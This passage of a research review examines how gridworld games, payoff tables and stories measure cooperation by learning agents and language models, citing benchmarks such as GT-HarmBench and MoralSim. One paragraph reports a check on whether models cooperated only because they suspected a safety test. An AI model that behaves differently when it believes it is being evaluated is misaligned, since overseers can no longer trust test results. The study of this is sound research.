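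| T | An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one | One every 6 steps, from step 20 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| P | Each of two aggressive agents | One every 15 steps, from step 20 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With 0.9, the aggressive agent's apples come too late to be worth fighting for. T then falls below R and P below S, so the agents have no reason to defect and the dilemma disappears, although the grid and the apples are the same. In the actual experiments, agents with higher discount factors defected more readily.

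Even when the grid's payoffs are in the right order, they are rarely the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the original table. That could matter for language models, because Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changes how often the models cooperate. To compare the two levels, researchers could measure the grid's payoffs and then use those numbers in the table.

Deciding which policies count as cooperative is also harder than in a table. An agent that fires its beam once in a thousand steps is hardly a defector, and one that fires at every opportunity clearly is, but many policies fall in between. Leibo and colleagues therefore need a graded measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one as defecting, and the rest as neither. Moving a threshold changes which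 policies are used to calculate the payoffs and can change all four, so an empirical payoff matrix describes a gridworld as played by a particular selection of agents.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried the method on two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

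The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error for 40 million steps. They became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples grew back faster than one agent could eat them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

To build the payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the settings with plenty of apples and aggressive ones from the settings with few. They played these policies against each other at each combination of apple growth and removal time. Most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arose because an aggressive agent could take everything from a peaceful one. Fear arose because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents each had some because they took turns removing each other.

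In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is higher if both are close. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the set distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the empirical payoff matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken.

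Both games can therefore have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the payoffs alone don't predict how network size affects agents' behavior. When Leibo and colleagues compared two sizes of neural network, the larger one made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The other two properties they varied, the discount factor and the amount of stored experience an agent learned from, each had the same effect in both games.

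Their explanation is that defection is the harder behaviour to learn in Gathering, and cooperation is in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting with a partner takes more skill than hunting alone. They didn't measure these difficulties separately, but the explanation fits both results. It also means that payoffs alone aren't enough to interpret a change in cooperation on a complexity ladder. A more capable agent may be more aggressive in a grid than a weaker one because only the more capable agent can aim.

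### A Stag Hunt on a 5 by 5 grid

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by Yasir, Howes and colleagues, gives the clearest example of a game changing in a grid, using a set of eight Stag Hunts. Two agents share a grid of 25 cells with a stag and two plants, and both can see the whole grid. If both stand on the stag's cell at the same time, each gets 25 points. An agent alone on that cell gets −1, and an agent on a plant gets 2. An agent stops moving once it has received a reward, and the episode ends when both have received one.

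The variants differ in three features. The stag's behavior is either predictable or random, and the other two features are either fixed or random. Yasir and colleagues trained a pair of agents five times in each variant, for 4 million steps per run. Each agent learned independently and treated the other as part of the environment. Two agents that always hunt together earn a combined 50 points per episode, while two that always forage earn 4.

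| Variant | Agents start | Stag starts | Stag moves | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFF | In the corners | In the centre | Towards the nearest agent | A mix that includes hunting |
| RFF | At random | In the centre | Towards the nearest agent | A mix that includes hunting |
| FRF | In the corners | At random | Towards the nearest agent | A mix that includes hunting |
| RRF | At random | At random | Towards the nearest agent | A mix that includes hunting |
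| FFR | In the corners | In the centre | At random | Foraging |
| RFR | At random | In the centre | At random | Foraging |
| FRR | In the corners | At random | At random | A mix that includes hunting |
| RRR | At random | At random | At random | Foraging |

Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the worse equilibrium, but the effect does not simply grow with the number of random features. Agents ended up foraging in FFR, which has one random feature, but not in RRF or FRR, which have two. The stag moves randomly in all three variants that ended in foraging, but it also does so in FRR, which differs from FFR only in placing the stag at random too. The paper doesn't explain this exception, and with five runs per variant, chance may have played a part.

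The foraging is surprising because the payoffs strongly favour hunting. If the partner hunts with probability p, an agent that hunts has an expected payoff of 25p − (1 − p), or 26p − 1. Foraging always gives 2, so hunting is better on average whenever p is above 3/26, or about 11.5%.

By the usual test, from the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, hunting is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the safer one when a player is unsure what the other will do. Yasir and colleagues give that label to foraging. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies what each player would lose by being the only one to switch away from it, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A player loses 23 points by switching away from mutual hunting and 3 by switching away from mutual foraging, so the products are 23² = 529 for hunting and 3² = 9 for foraging. Foraging was therefore not the cautious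 choice in the payoff table, and the agents must have ended up there for some other reason.

### Lower payoffs or harder learning?

One possible explanation is that the randomly moving stag changed the payoffs. To measure the payoffs, Yasir and colleagues needed agents that hunted. They trained some with no reward for foraging and a small penalty for every step, then returned them to the original game, where they still hunted some of the time. The table below gives the first player's average payoffs when these agents played each other and the foragers, with the threshold calculated as above.

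| | Intended | FFR | RFR | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative (R) | 25 | 15.29 | 10.76 | 8.38 |
| Cooperative against a forager (S) | −1 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Forager against a cooperative agent (T) | 2 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Both foragers (P) | 2 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| Hunting pays if the partner hunts more often than | 11.5% | 10.1% | 14.4% | 19.2% |

The payoff for mutual cooperation fell by between 39% and 66%, but the game remained a Stag Hunt in which hunting was risk-dominant. A player needed to be only about 10% to 20% sure that its partner would hunt for hunting to be the better choice. The lower payoffs alone can't explain why agents gave up hunting almost entirely.

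These results may also reflect the agents' abilities more than the effect of the grid. If every failed hunt ended with both agents on plants, an average of 15.29 would mean that the pair caught the stag in 58% of episodes, and an average of 8.38 would mean 28%. More skilful agents could probably do much better, because the published rules don't seem to stop them from meeting in an empty cell and then moving together, so that neither reaches the stag alone.

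The more likely explanation is that hunting was hard to discover. In the payoff table, an agent needs a partner that chooses to hunt, but in the grid the partner has to reach the same cell at the same step. Agents wander at random at the start of training, so a partner is on any given cell about one time in 25, or 4%. Stepping onto the stag then earns an average of 26 × 0.04 − 1 = 0.04 points, compared with 2 for a plant, so agents soon learn to avoid the stag. Agents can meet at the stag more easily if it walks towards them.

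Two further experiments support this. Yasir and colleagues searched for better training settings in the three failed variants and then trained the agents for twelve times as long, but they still foraged. They also trained a single program to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it did poorly in the same three variants. That program had no partner to distrust, so fear can't have been the reason. Since agents that had first practised hunting kept doing it, the agents seem to have had trouble reaching the better equilibrium, not staying in it.

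### The Coin Game

The Coin Game is a popular gridworld version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of multi-agent environments, describes a red and a blue player who move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

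Whether this is a dilemma depends on how much time a player saves by ignoring colour. Suppose a player who takes only its own colour collects one coin every ten steps, while a player who takes whichever coin is nearer collects 1.5, half of them the wrong colour. Then R is 1, T is 1.5, S is 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5, and P is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which is the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If ignoring colour saved no time, T would equal R and S would equal P, and nobody would have a reason to defect. These rates are invented and leave out competition for the same coin, but they show that grid size can matter as much as the points.

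*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, by Khan, Willi and colleagues, criticises the Coin Game for a different reason, which is that agents can do well in it without memory. The paper studies agents that learn to influence how their partners learn. This should often require memory, since an agent can punish a defection only if it knows that one occurred. In a repeated table game called matching pennies, an agent with memory earned 0.9 points per round from its partner and one without memory earned nothing. In the Coin Game, the agent without memory did slightly better, with 5.44 points per episode compared with 4.63.

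The positions on the grid show what just happened. If both players and a coin are on the same cell, both were almost certainly chasing the same coin, so one of them was after the wrong colour. An agent can therefore punish a defection that it doesn't remember. Khan and colleagues also found that experienced agents could collect every coin before a beginner reached any. The beginner then learned nothing, which a researcher could mistake for the result of a clever strategy. They conclude that the game is unsuitable for studying behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

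They prefer grids that contain the payoff table, like the Melting Pot game in which players collect red and green objects and then interact. In their version, the agent with memory earned 22.4 points and the one without earned 16.2. So a grid has to match the table in both its payoffs and what the agents know.

### Language models that nobody trained for the grid

All the agents so far learned their behaviour inside the grid. Language models already have habits from earlier training, so researchers can test whether those habits persist there. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put eight recent models into two gridworlds without training them for the task. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, and agents have to work out which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain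 nearby.

Each team was five copies of one model. The agents couldn't talk, and they were told that only the apples they ate themselves counted towards their score. They played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and could keep notes from one trial to the next.

Four payoffs cannot describe a game with more than two players. Researchers can instead use a Schelling diagram, which shows what a cooperator and a defector would each earn for every possible number of other players who cooperate. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) used these diagrams to check that four gridworlds, including Cleanup and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas and to identify the type of each. Guo and colleagues drew their Schelling diagrams by telling some copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about themselves.

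In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the others cooperated, so both greed and fear were present. OpenCleanup had greed but no fear. A single cooperator among four defectors earned more than a defector in a group without cooperators, because nobody gets apples unless someone cleans. Among two-player games, OpenHarvest resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma and OpenCleanup resembles Chicken. These results depend on how one model interpreted its instructions and come from only three runs for each mix of players.

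In OpenHarvest, every team eventually ate its orchard bare. Claude Opus 5.5's orchards lasted much longer than the others, but from the third trial on, nearly all its agents gave up on restraint. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". In OpenCleanup, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. That can be a sensible division of labour, so Guo and colleagues also counted the total waste removed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 teams kept cleaning about as much as before, while four other models cleaned less and earned less, which looks more like free-riding.

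When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river even though two of the others almost stopped. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, it stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw the others take them.

The diagrams suggest that a skilful agent that cared only about its own score might behave much as Claude did in both games. In OpenCleanup, cleaning can be the better choice even for a selfish agent if too few others do it, while in OpenHarvest restraint only lowers the agent's score. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Claude is generous in one game and selfish in the other. Researchers could test it by changing how much cleaning the river needs, so that a lone cleaner no longer benefits, and seeing whether Claude still cleans.

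Differences in skill also make the models harder to compare. By the end of OpenHarvest, most models had learned a similar share of the hidden apple values, but Claude Opus 5.5 picked 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with 35% to 52% for the others. Part of its higher score therefore came from better harvesting rather than restraint.

### Language models trained for the grid

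Weaker models may be unable to play at all. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) gave small models the basic moves of Cleanup, such as turning left or firing the cleaning beam, and the models scored zero. One model chose the cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions but never turned to face the dirt. Counting uses of the cleaning beam to measure cooperation, as Leibo and colleagues counted uses of the attacking beam, would have made this model look highly cooperative.

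Mao and Perrault replaced the basic moves with a menu of feasible actions, such as "clean the dirt at this spot", and let a program work out the steps. In Commons Harvest, a game about sharing apple patches, the menu alone raised the same model's score from zero to about 77 apples. If a ladder changes how an agent enters its moves, scores may therefore differ hugely for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

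The model also needed training in Cleanup and in Overcooked, a cooking game. Mao and Perrault gave each agent its own small set of trainable weights and rewarded all of them for the team's total. In Cleanup, three agents became cleaners, three became eaters and one barely moved. In a version of Overcooked where either cook could make soup alone, one did nearly all the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time, which the score alone would not have shown. When neither could make soup alone, they learned to pass ingredients across the counter. The score alone would also not have shown how many patches survived in Commons Harvest. The trained agents ate only modestly more than the untrained ones, but they kept about 2.5 of the six patches alive to the end, while the untrained agents had destroyed all six by the halfway point.

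These results provide little evidence of how the agents would handle a social dilemma. The grid is the same as in a test of selfish agents, but the shared reward changes the game by removing the conflict. A cleaner that eats nothing receives the same reward as the agent that eats the most, so it has no reason to defect.

The same is true when one program controls everybody. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code that all ten agents followed, and improved it after seeing the results. When the models saw only the average reward, their programs for Gathering included elaborate combat routines. When they also saw measures such as equality and peace, their programs divided the map into territories and stopped attacking. Gemini's programs collected almost the same amount either way, 4.58 and 4.59 points per step for the whole group. *Discovering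 Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) acknowledges that shared code turns the dilemma into a joint planning problem, so the solutions are not agreements between self-interested agents.

Training can also give a model a tendency that carries over to other games. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a Qwen3-14B model trained to cooperate in the Red-Black Game, an exercise based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers then placed 100 copies of it, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade. Another 100 agents used the original model. Both groups had the same instructions to exploit others but behaved very differently. This difference is better evidence of a disposition than good play in the training game. But the study compares only one trained model with the original, so it can't show whether the most cooperative of several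 models in the Red-Black Game would also be the most cooperative in Sugarscape.

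## Whether behaviour survives a change from payoff table to story

Turning a payoff table into a story changes the game less than turning it into a grid world. Players still choose between two actions, without having to move or aim, so researchers should find it easier to explain any change in behaviour. But people react strongly even to a new name for a game. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which they called the Community Game for some players and the Wall Street Game for others. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game. People who knew the players failed to predict which of them would cooperate, and underestimated how much the name would matter.

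This is an effect of framing, the wording and story used to present a game whose payoffs stay the same. The name may affect cooperation by changing what players expect from each other. *Investigating Dishonesty* summarises later experiments, including work by Ellingsen and colleagues, in which such effects disappeared when the players moved one after the other. The second player has then seen the partner's move and doesn't need the name to guess it. Expectations shouldn't matter to a selfish player, who does better by defecting whatever the partner does, but they matter to someone who is willing to cooperate if the partner does.

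### Four games in five social settings

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran an early test of framing on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They used four games that each arrange the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2 differently: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (also called Chicken) and Prisoner's Delight, in which each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Five stories presented the players as heads of state, chief executives, industry leaders discussing environmental rules, colleagues competing for a promotion, or friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times per model and always gave the payoffs in points.

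The influence of each game and setting was measured by how much worse a statistical model predicted the language models' choices without it. For GPT-3.5, a setting mattered about three times as much as a game on average. For GPT-4 it was the other way round, and for LLaMa-2 the games mattered only slightly more. GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the two games where mutual cooperation pays best and defected in the two where exploiting the other player pays best. But between friends, it cooperated in nearly every case, whatever the game. GPT-3.5 often defected even in Prisoner's Delight, where mutual cooperation pays best, and in one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3.

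The setting with friends may have changed GPT-4's goal as well as the wording of the game. When GPT-4 explained why it had cooperated with a friend in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it described its goal as benefiting the friendship, but in the business setting it described both firms as maximising profit. If its goal did change, it was playing a different game in each setting, even if the points were identical.

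### Does the story contain the intended game?

Lorè and Heydari kept the payoffs as numbers. In a story that conveys them only in words, the writer may accidentally describe another game. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked crowdworkers and a GPT-3 model to write scenarios for several games. They found it hard to create Prisoner's Dilemmas from numerical payoffs, so they had the writers explain why three statements were true of their scenario:

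- Both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- Each side prefers to defect whatever the other does.
- A side that gains by defecting does so at the other's expense.

Even with this help, the results were poor. After editing the crowdworkers' Prisoner's Dilemmas, the researchers accepted only 58% of them, compared with 95% of the scenarios about punishing someone who broke an agreement. Crowdworkers accepted 34% of the model's Prisoner's Dilemmas. Judging was also difficult, and in the worst case the judges accepted 85% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas they should have rejected.

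One of the model's scenarios leaves the payoffs ambiguous. Microsoft and Apple can share their patents, which helps both, or keep them. A company that shares while the other doesn't is at a disadvantage. Chan and colleagues chose this as a particularly good fit for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the story never makes clear that a company does better by keeping its patents when the other shares. If sharing is the better reply to sharing, the game is a Stag Hunt, and a model that shares its patents isn't giving up anything.

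*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, to write scenarios for six games. GPT-5.1 first went through the 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. It classed 604 of them as strategic interactions and matched each to one or more games, which made 1,816 pairs. For each pair, it wrote a story from both players' points of view and attached numerical payoffs that did not appear in the text. It then scored the stories for realism and fit to the game, and the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both became the benchmark. Almost 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories passed, but only 65% of the Stag Hunt stories did.

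In one of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, two psychiatrists at partner hospitals are recruiting patients for a drug trial. Each can explain the risks in full or pressure patients to sign. The narrator does best by applying pressure while the colleague explains the risks, and worst when the roles are reversed. Both do worse if they both apply pressure than if they both explain the risks.

A program confirmed that the attached payoffs were in the right order for 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios (99.7%). In all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, mutual cooperation also gives the highest total payoff. That isn't true of Lorè and Heydari's version, where two cooperators earn 10 points between them while a defector and a cooperator earn 12. But the program checked only the numbers, not the scenario text, which is all the models were given in the main test.

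To check the stories' wording, two members of the research team read 30 stories, five for each game, and sorted them by game without seeing the payoffs. They gave the same answer for 26, or 87%. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be about 70% to 95%, and their agreement doesn't show that they identified the intended game. Better evidence comes from models that had no part in writing the stories. When asked to identify the type of game, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 91% of the time. So most of the stories probably convey the intended game, at least to a capable model.

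### The same dilemmas with and without stories

Cobben and colleagues asked 15 models to recommend an action for each side of every story. The table below shows, for eight of the models, how often a model's two recommendations together produced the highest total payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both sides cooperated. The last row shows how the average changed when 14 of the models saw only the payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. The table omits the sixth game, which has no conflict of interest, because nearly every model got it right.

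| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 68% | 70% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 44% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 45% | 72% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 90% | 66% | 72% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 40% | 31% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 57% | 85% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 50% | 26% | 85% |
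| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 50% | 20% | 88% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 80% |
| Change without the story (points) | −47 | +2 | −23 | −11 | +18 |

The models differed most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a story about two rival states negotiating over autonomous weapons, Claude recommended limiting the weapons and Grok recommended accelerating their deployment. Chance explains little of such differences. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of the stories, a model's overall score typically varied by less than two percentage points.

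These scores are stricter than ordinary cooperation rates because a model gets credit only when both of its choices are cooperative. GPT-5.2 cooperated on both sides of 59% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and defected on both sides of 21%. In most of the rest, it cooperated on one side and defected on the other, so it cooperated in roughly 69% of its individual decisions.

Without the stories, average cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma across the 14 models fell from 50% to 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 98% to about zero. Only GPT-4o (29%) and Llama 3.3 70B (8%) still cooperated noticeably often. In a test that used only the payoff tables, Claude and Grok would have seemed to behave identically.

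Whether payoff tables made the models more selfish depended on the game. In Chicken, the average hardly changed, and in the Stag Hunt both Claude models reached the best outcome 20 percentage points more often without the story. Models that see only a table may look for an action that is better whatever the other player does, and take it. This would explain why cooperation collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken, which has no such action.

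In a third version, Cobben and colleagues kept the story and added the numerical payoffs. This also made the models less cooperative, but the effect was much smaller than that of removing the story. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken together, the models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often and a Nash equilibrium 7.7 points more often. Even if the whole decline came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the drop in that game would be about 20 points, less than half the effect of removing the story. The results varied widely between models. The decline was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed and Grok became more cooperative.

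The stories might have raised cooperation because the models suspected a safety test and cooperated to pass it. Cobben and colleagues had another model search 2,666 samples of reasoning for signs of this, and it found nine cases. That makes the explanation less likely, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Stories that make defection wrong

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoralSim, a set of repeated games whose stories give the players moral reasons to cooperate. In one story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, two companies can secretly use a harmful formula in a cleaning product advertised as environmentally safe. In the third, two AI companies can violate users' privacy to improve their models. The tested agents had no explicit goal, and their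 partners either always cooperated or always defected. The table below shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pool.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
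| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories, raising the average from 17% to 41%. Their ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 between the two columns. In GT-HarmBench, by contrast, removing the stories erased most of the differences between models. One reason may be that several models in MoralSim cooperated fairly often even in the neutral version, so there were differences left to compare.

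The models still responded to incentives, and all of them cooperated less when they could go bankrupt. But in the public goods stories, contributions only move money from one player to the other. In one example, a player pays 93 into the pool, the partner pays nothing, and each gets 46.5 back. The two players gain nothing in total, so these stories are not social dilemmas in the usual sense. An agent that contributes must have a reason other than joint gain, such as honouring the contract or protecting the environment. Every model nevertheless cooperated more in the public goods game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

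Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. If harm to outsiders were the main influence, we would expect the opposite, because breaking the contract hurts only the other partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models treat partners better than competitors. But the contract story also includes a promise between the players, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the promise from that of the partnership.

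### Changing the format but not the facts

In a small test, Backmann and colleagues also checked whether rewording the prompts would change behaviour. They wrote three paraphrases for each of two experimental set-ups and gave them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation differed from the original by 1.8 percentage points on average. By comparison, the moral stories, which added facts to the prompts, had raised it by 48 points for GPT-4o and by almost 15 for DeepSeek-R1.

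*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* found much larger effects from changes in format. In this May 2026 audit, models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every agent was told to be strategic and maximise its payoff, in either plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The largest difference between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

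The effect was just as large against a partner that always cooperated, even though such a partner can't amplify a small difference the way a copy can, by answering one early defection with many more. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose, which is the largest difference these payoffs allow, so it must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose.

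The audit also changed the game's instructions and the format of the agents' memory. Models cooperated more when the instructions described the two actions as cooperating fairly and exploiting. Moral labels have a similar effect on people, according to *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*. Recording past rounds as a narrative instead of a table, or adding summary statistics, usually changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by less than 10 percentage points.

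The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. They tested different models, and Backmann and colleagues reworded the scenario, while the audit reformatted the description of the agent. Two older models handled a few paraphrases well, but the audit's results make it risky to assume from this that paraphrases are harmless.

GT-HarmBench includes a similar check in its Coordination game, where two players have to choose the same option without talking. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, the models' success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points. The models that lost more had probably been relying on both players choosing whichever option came first.

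### Is a changed choice a mistake?

Lorè and Heydari argue that, in game theory, behaviour should stay the same as long as the incentives do. On this view, a model that cooperates in a story but defects in the matching payoff table is unstable. This view makes sense for the audit's agents, which were told to maximise their payoff but behaved differently because of bullet points.

The argument is weaker for the story about the drug trial. Its payoffs describe what happens to the two psychiatrists, but pressuring patients also harms the patients. In game theory, a payoff is supposed to reflect everything a player cares about, so if an agent cares about the patients, the numbers in the table are not its payoffs.

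Suppose the table contains payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the agent counts the harm it does to patients as a loss of 2.5 points. Pressuring patients is then worth 2.5 instead of 5 if the colleague stays strict, and −1.5 instead of 1 if the colleague pressures them too. Staying strict is still worth 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it's better in both and the dilemma is gone. If the agent counts the harm as only 1.5 points, the payoffs become 3.5, 3, −0.5 and 0, and the game turns into Chicken. An agent that defects in the table and protects patients in the story could therefore have the same values in both.

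The audit allows for this by asking researchers to decide which changes are relevant to their claim. If behaviour changes with something irrelevant, such as the format of a description, the result depends on the implementation. If it changes with something relevant, researchers should limit their claim to the conditions they tested. But turning a payoff table into a story usually makes both relevant and irrelevant changes, so comparing the two can't show which changes affected behaviour.

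GT-HarmBench's three versions provide a partial answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed when the numbers were added to the stories, but it stopped cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the stories were removed. We would expect this from an agent that responds to the facts in the story. The GPT-5 models became less cooperative at both steps, even though adding the numbers removed no facts, so their behaviour seems to depend partly on presentation. Another possible explanation is that the numbers made the players' interests clearer or suggested that only those interests should count.

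A better control would vary the facts and the format separately. The apple market described earlier needs one because its story includes an agreement to send good apples, which the original payoff table lacks. Researchers could test both the table and the story with and without the agreement, which gives four versions. The cooperation rates below are invented.

| | Table, no agreement | Table with agreement | Story, no agreement | Story with agreement |
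|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 10% | 50% | 12% | 52% |
| Agent G | 10% | 12% | 50% | 52% |

A researcher who compared only the first and last versions would see an increase of 42 percentage points for both agents. The other two versions show that F responds to the agreement and G to the story. G isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the apples or the traders could matter to it for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

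Researchers should test each version in several paraphrases and formats. If F's cooperation varied by 40 points between a list and a paragraph, a 40-point increase after adding the agreement would be weak evidence that the agreement had an effect. Researchers should also ask the agents to state the payoff for each outcome, to check that the story hasn't led them to misunderstand the game.

They could then let the agent choose after seeing its partner's move, as in the follow-up experiments to the Wall Street Game. If the agreement no longer made a difference, it had probably worked by changing what F expected its partner to do. If F still kept its word more often, even after seeing the partner send rotten apples, the promise itself probably influenced its choice.

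A change in expectations can give players good reason to change their behaviour and still lead to a bad result. In GT-HarmBench's Chicken scenarios, Cobben and colleagues told each side that the other had promised to swerve. Driving straight on is the best reply to someone who will swerve, and models on both sides often did so. Crashes rose from 6% to 26%, and to 38% when the promise was a binding contract. A test for instability would not have flagged either player, because each was responding sensibly to new information.

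## Whether behaviour in simple games predicts behaviour in realistic ones

A company assembling a team of agents wants to know whether a simple game can predict how well a model will do on a long job with tools, other agents and a budget. For that, the models have to rank in the same order in the game and on the job, though their average score can differ.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether models' behaviour in simple games predicts how they perform in more realistic teamwork. The study used 41 open-weight models from twelve families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six economic games and then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports.

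### Six games for ten players

In the standard version of each game, ten players form two groups of five. Kumar and colleagues ran each game 50 times per model. The table shows what a player chooses in each game, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Game | The player's choice | Best for everyone | Selfish or cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort, when the lowest effort of all ten limits what everyone earns | 10 | 0 |
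| Common pool | Tokens to take from a pool, when whatever is left triples | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, followed by a chance to pay to punish members of one's own group | 0 | 10 |
| Collective risk | Tokens to give each round towards a target that averts a disaster | About 1 | 0 |
| O-Ring | Units to withdraw from a shared pool in order to do good work | 6 | 0 |
| Public goods | Tokens to give to one's own group | 10 | 0 |

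The common pool is a social dilemma. It starts with 100 tokens, and each of the ten players keeps what it takes. Whatever is left is tripled and split equally among them. Each player earns 30 if nobody takes anything, but only 10 if everyone takes 10. Yet each token a player takes raises its own earnings by 0.7 and lowers every other player's by 0.3.

O-Ring takes its name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one poor contribution can ruin a group's work. A group's output is

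1000 × (200 − W)/200 × (w₁/10) × (w₂/10) × (w₃/10) × (w₄/10) × (w₅/10)

where w₁ to w₅ are the withdrawals of its five members and W is the total withdrawn by all ten players. If both groups produce at least 50, each player earns 20 minus its own withdrawal. If either group falls short, the players get no reward and still pay for what they withdrew.

If everyone withdraws 6, each group produces 1000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, and each player earns 14. If everyone withdraws 5, output is about 23 and each player loses 5. If everyone withdraws 10, output is 500, far more than necessary, and each player earns 10.

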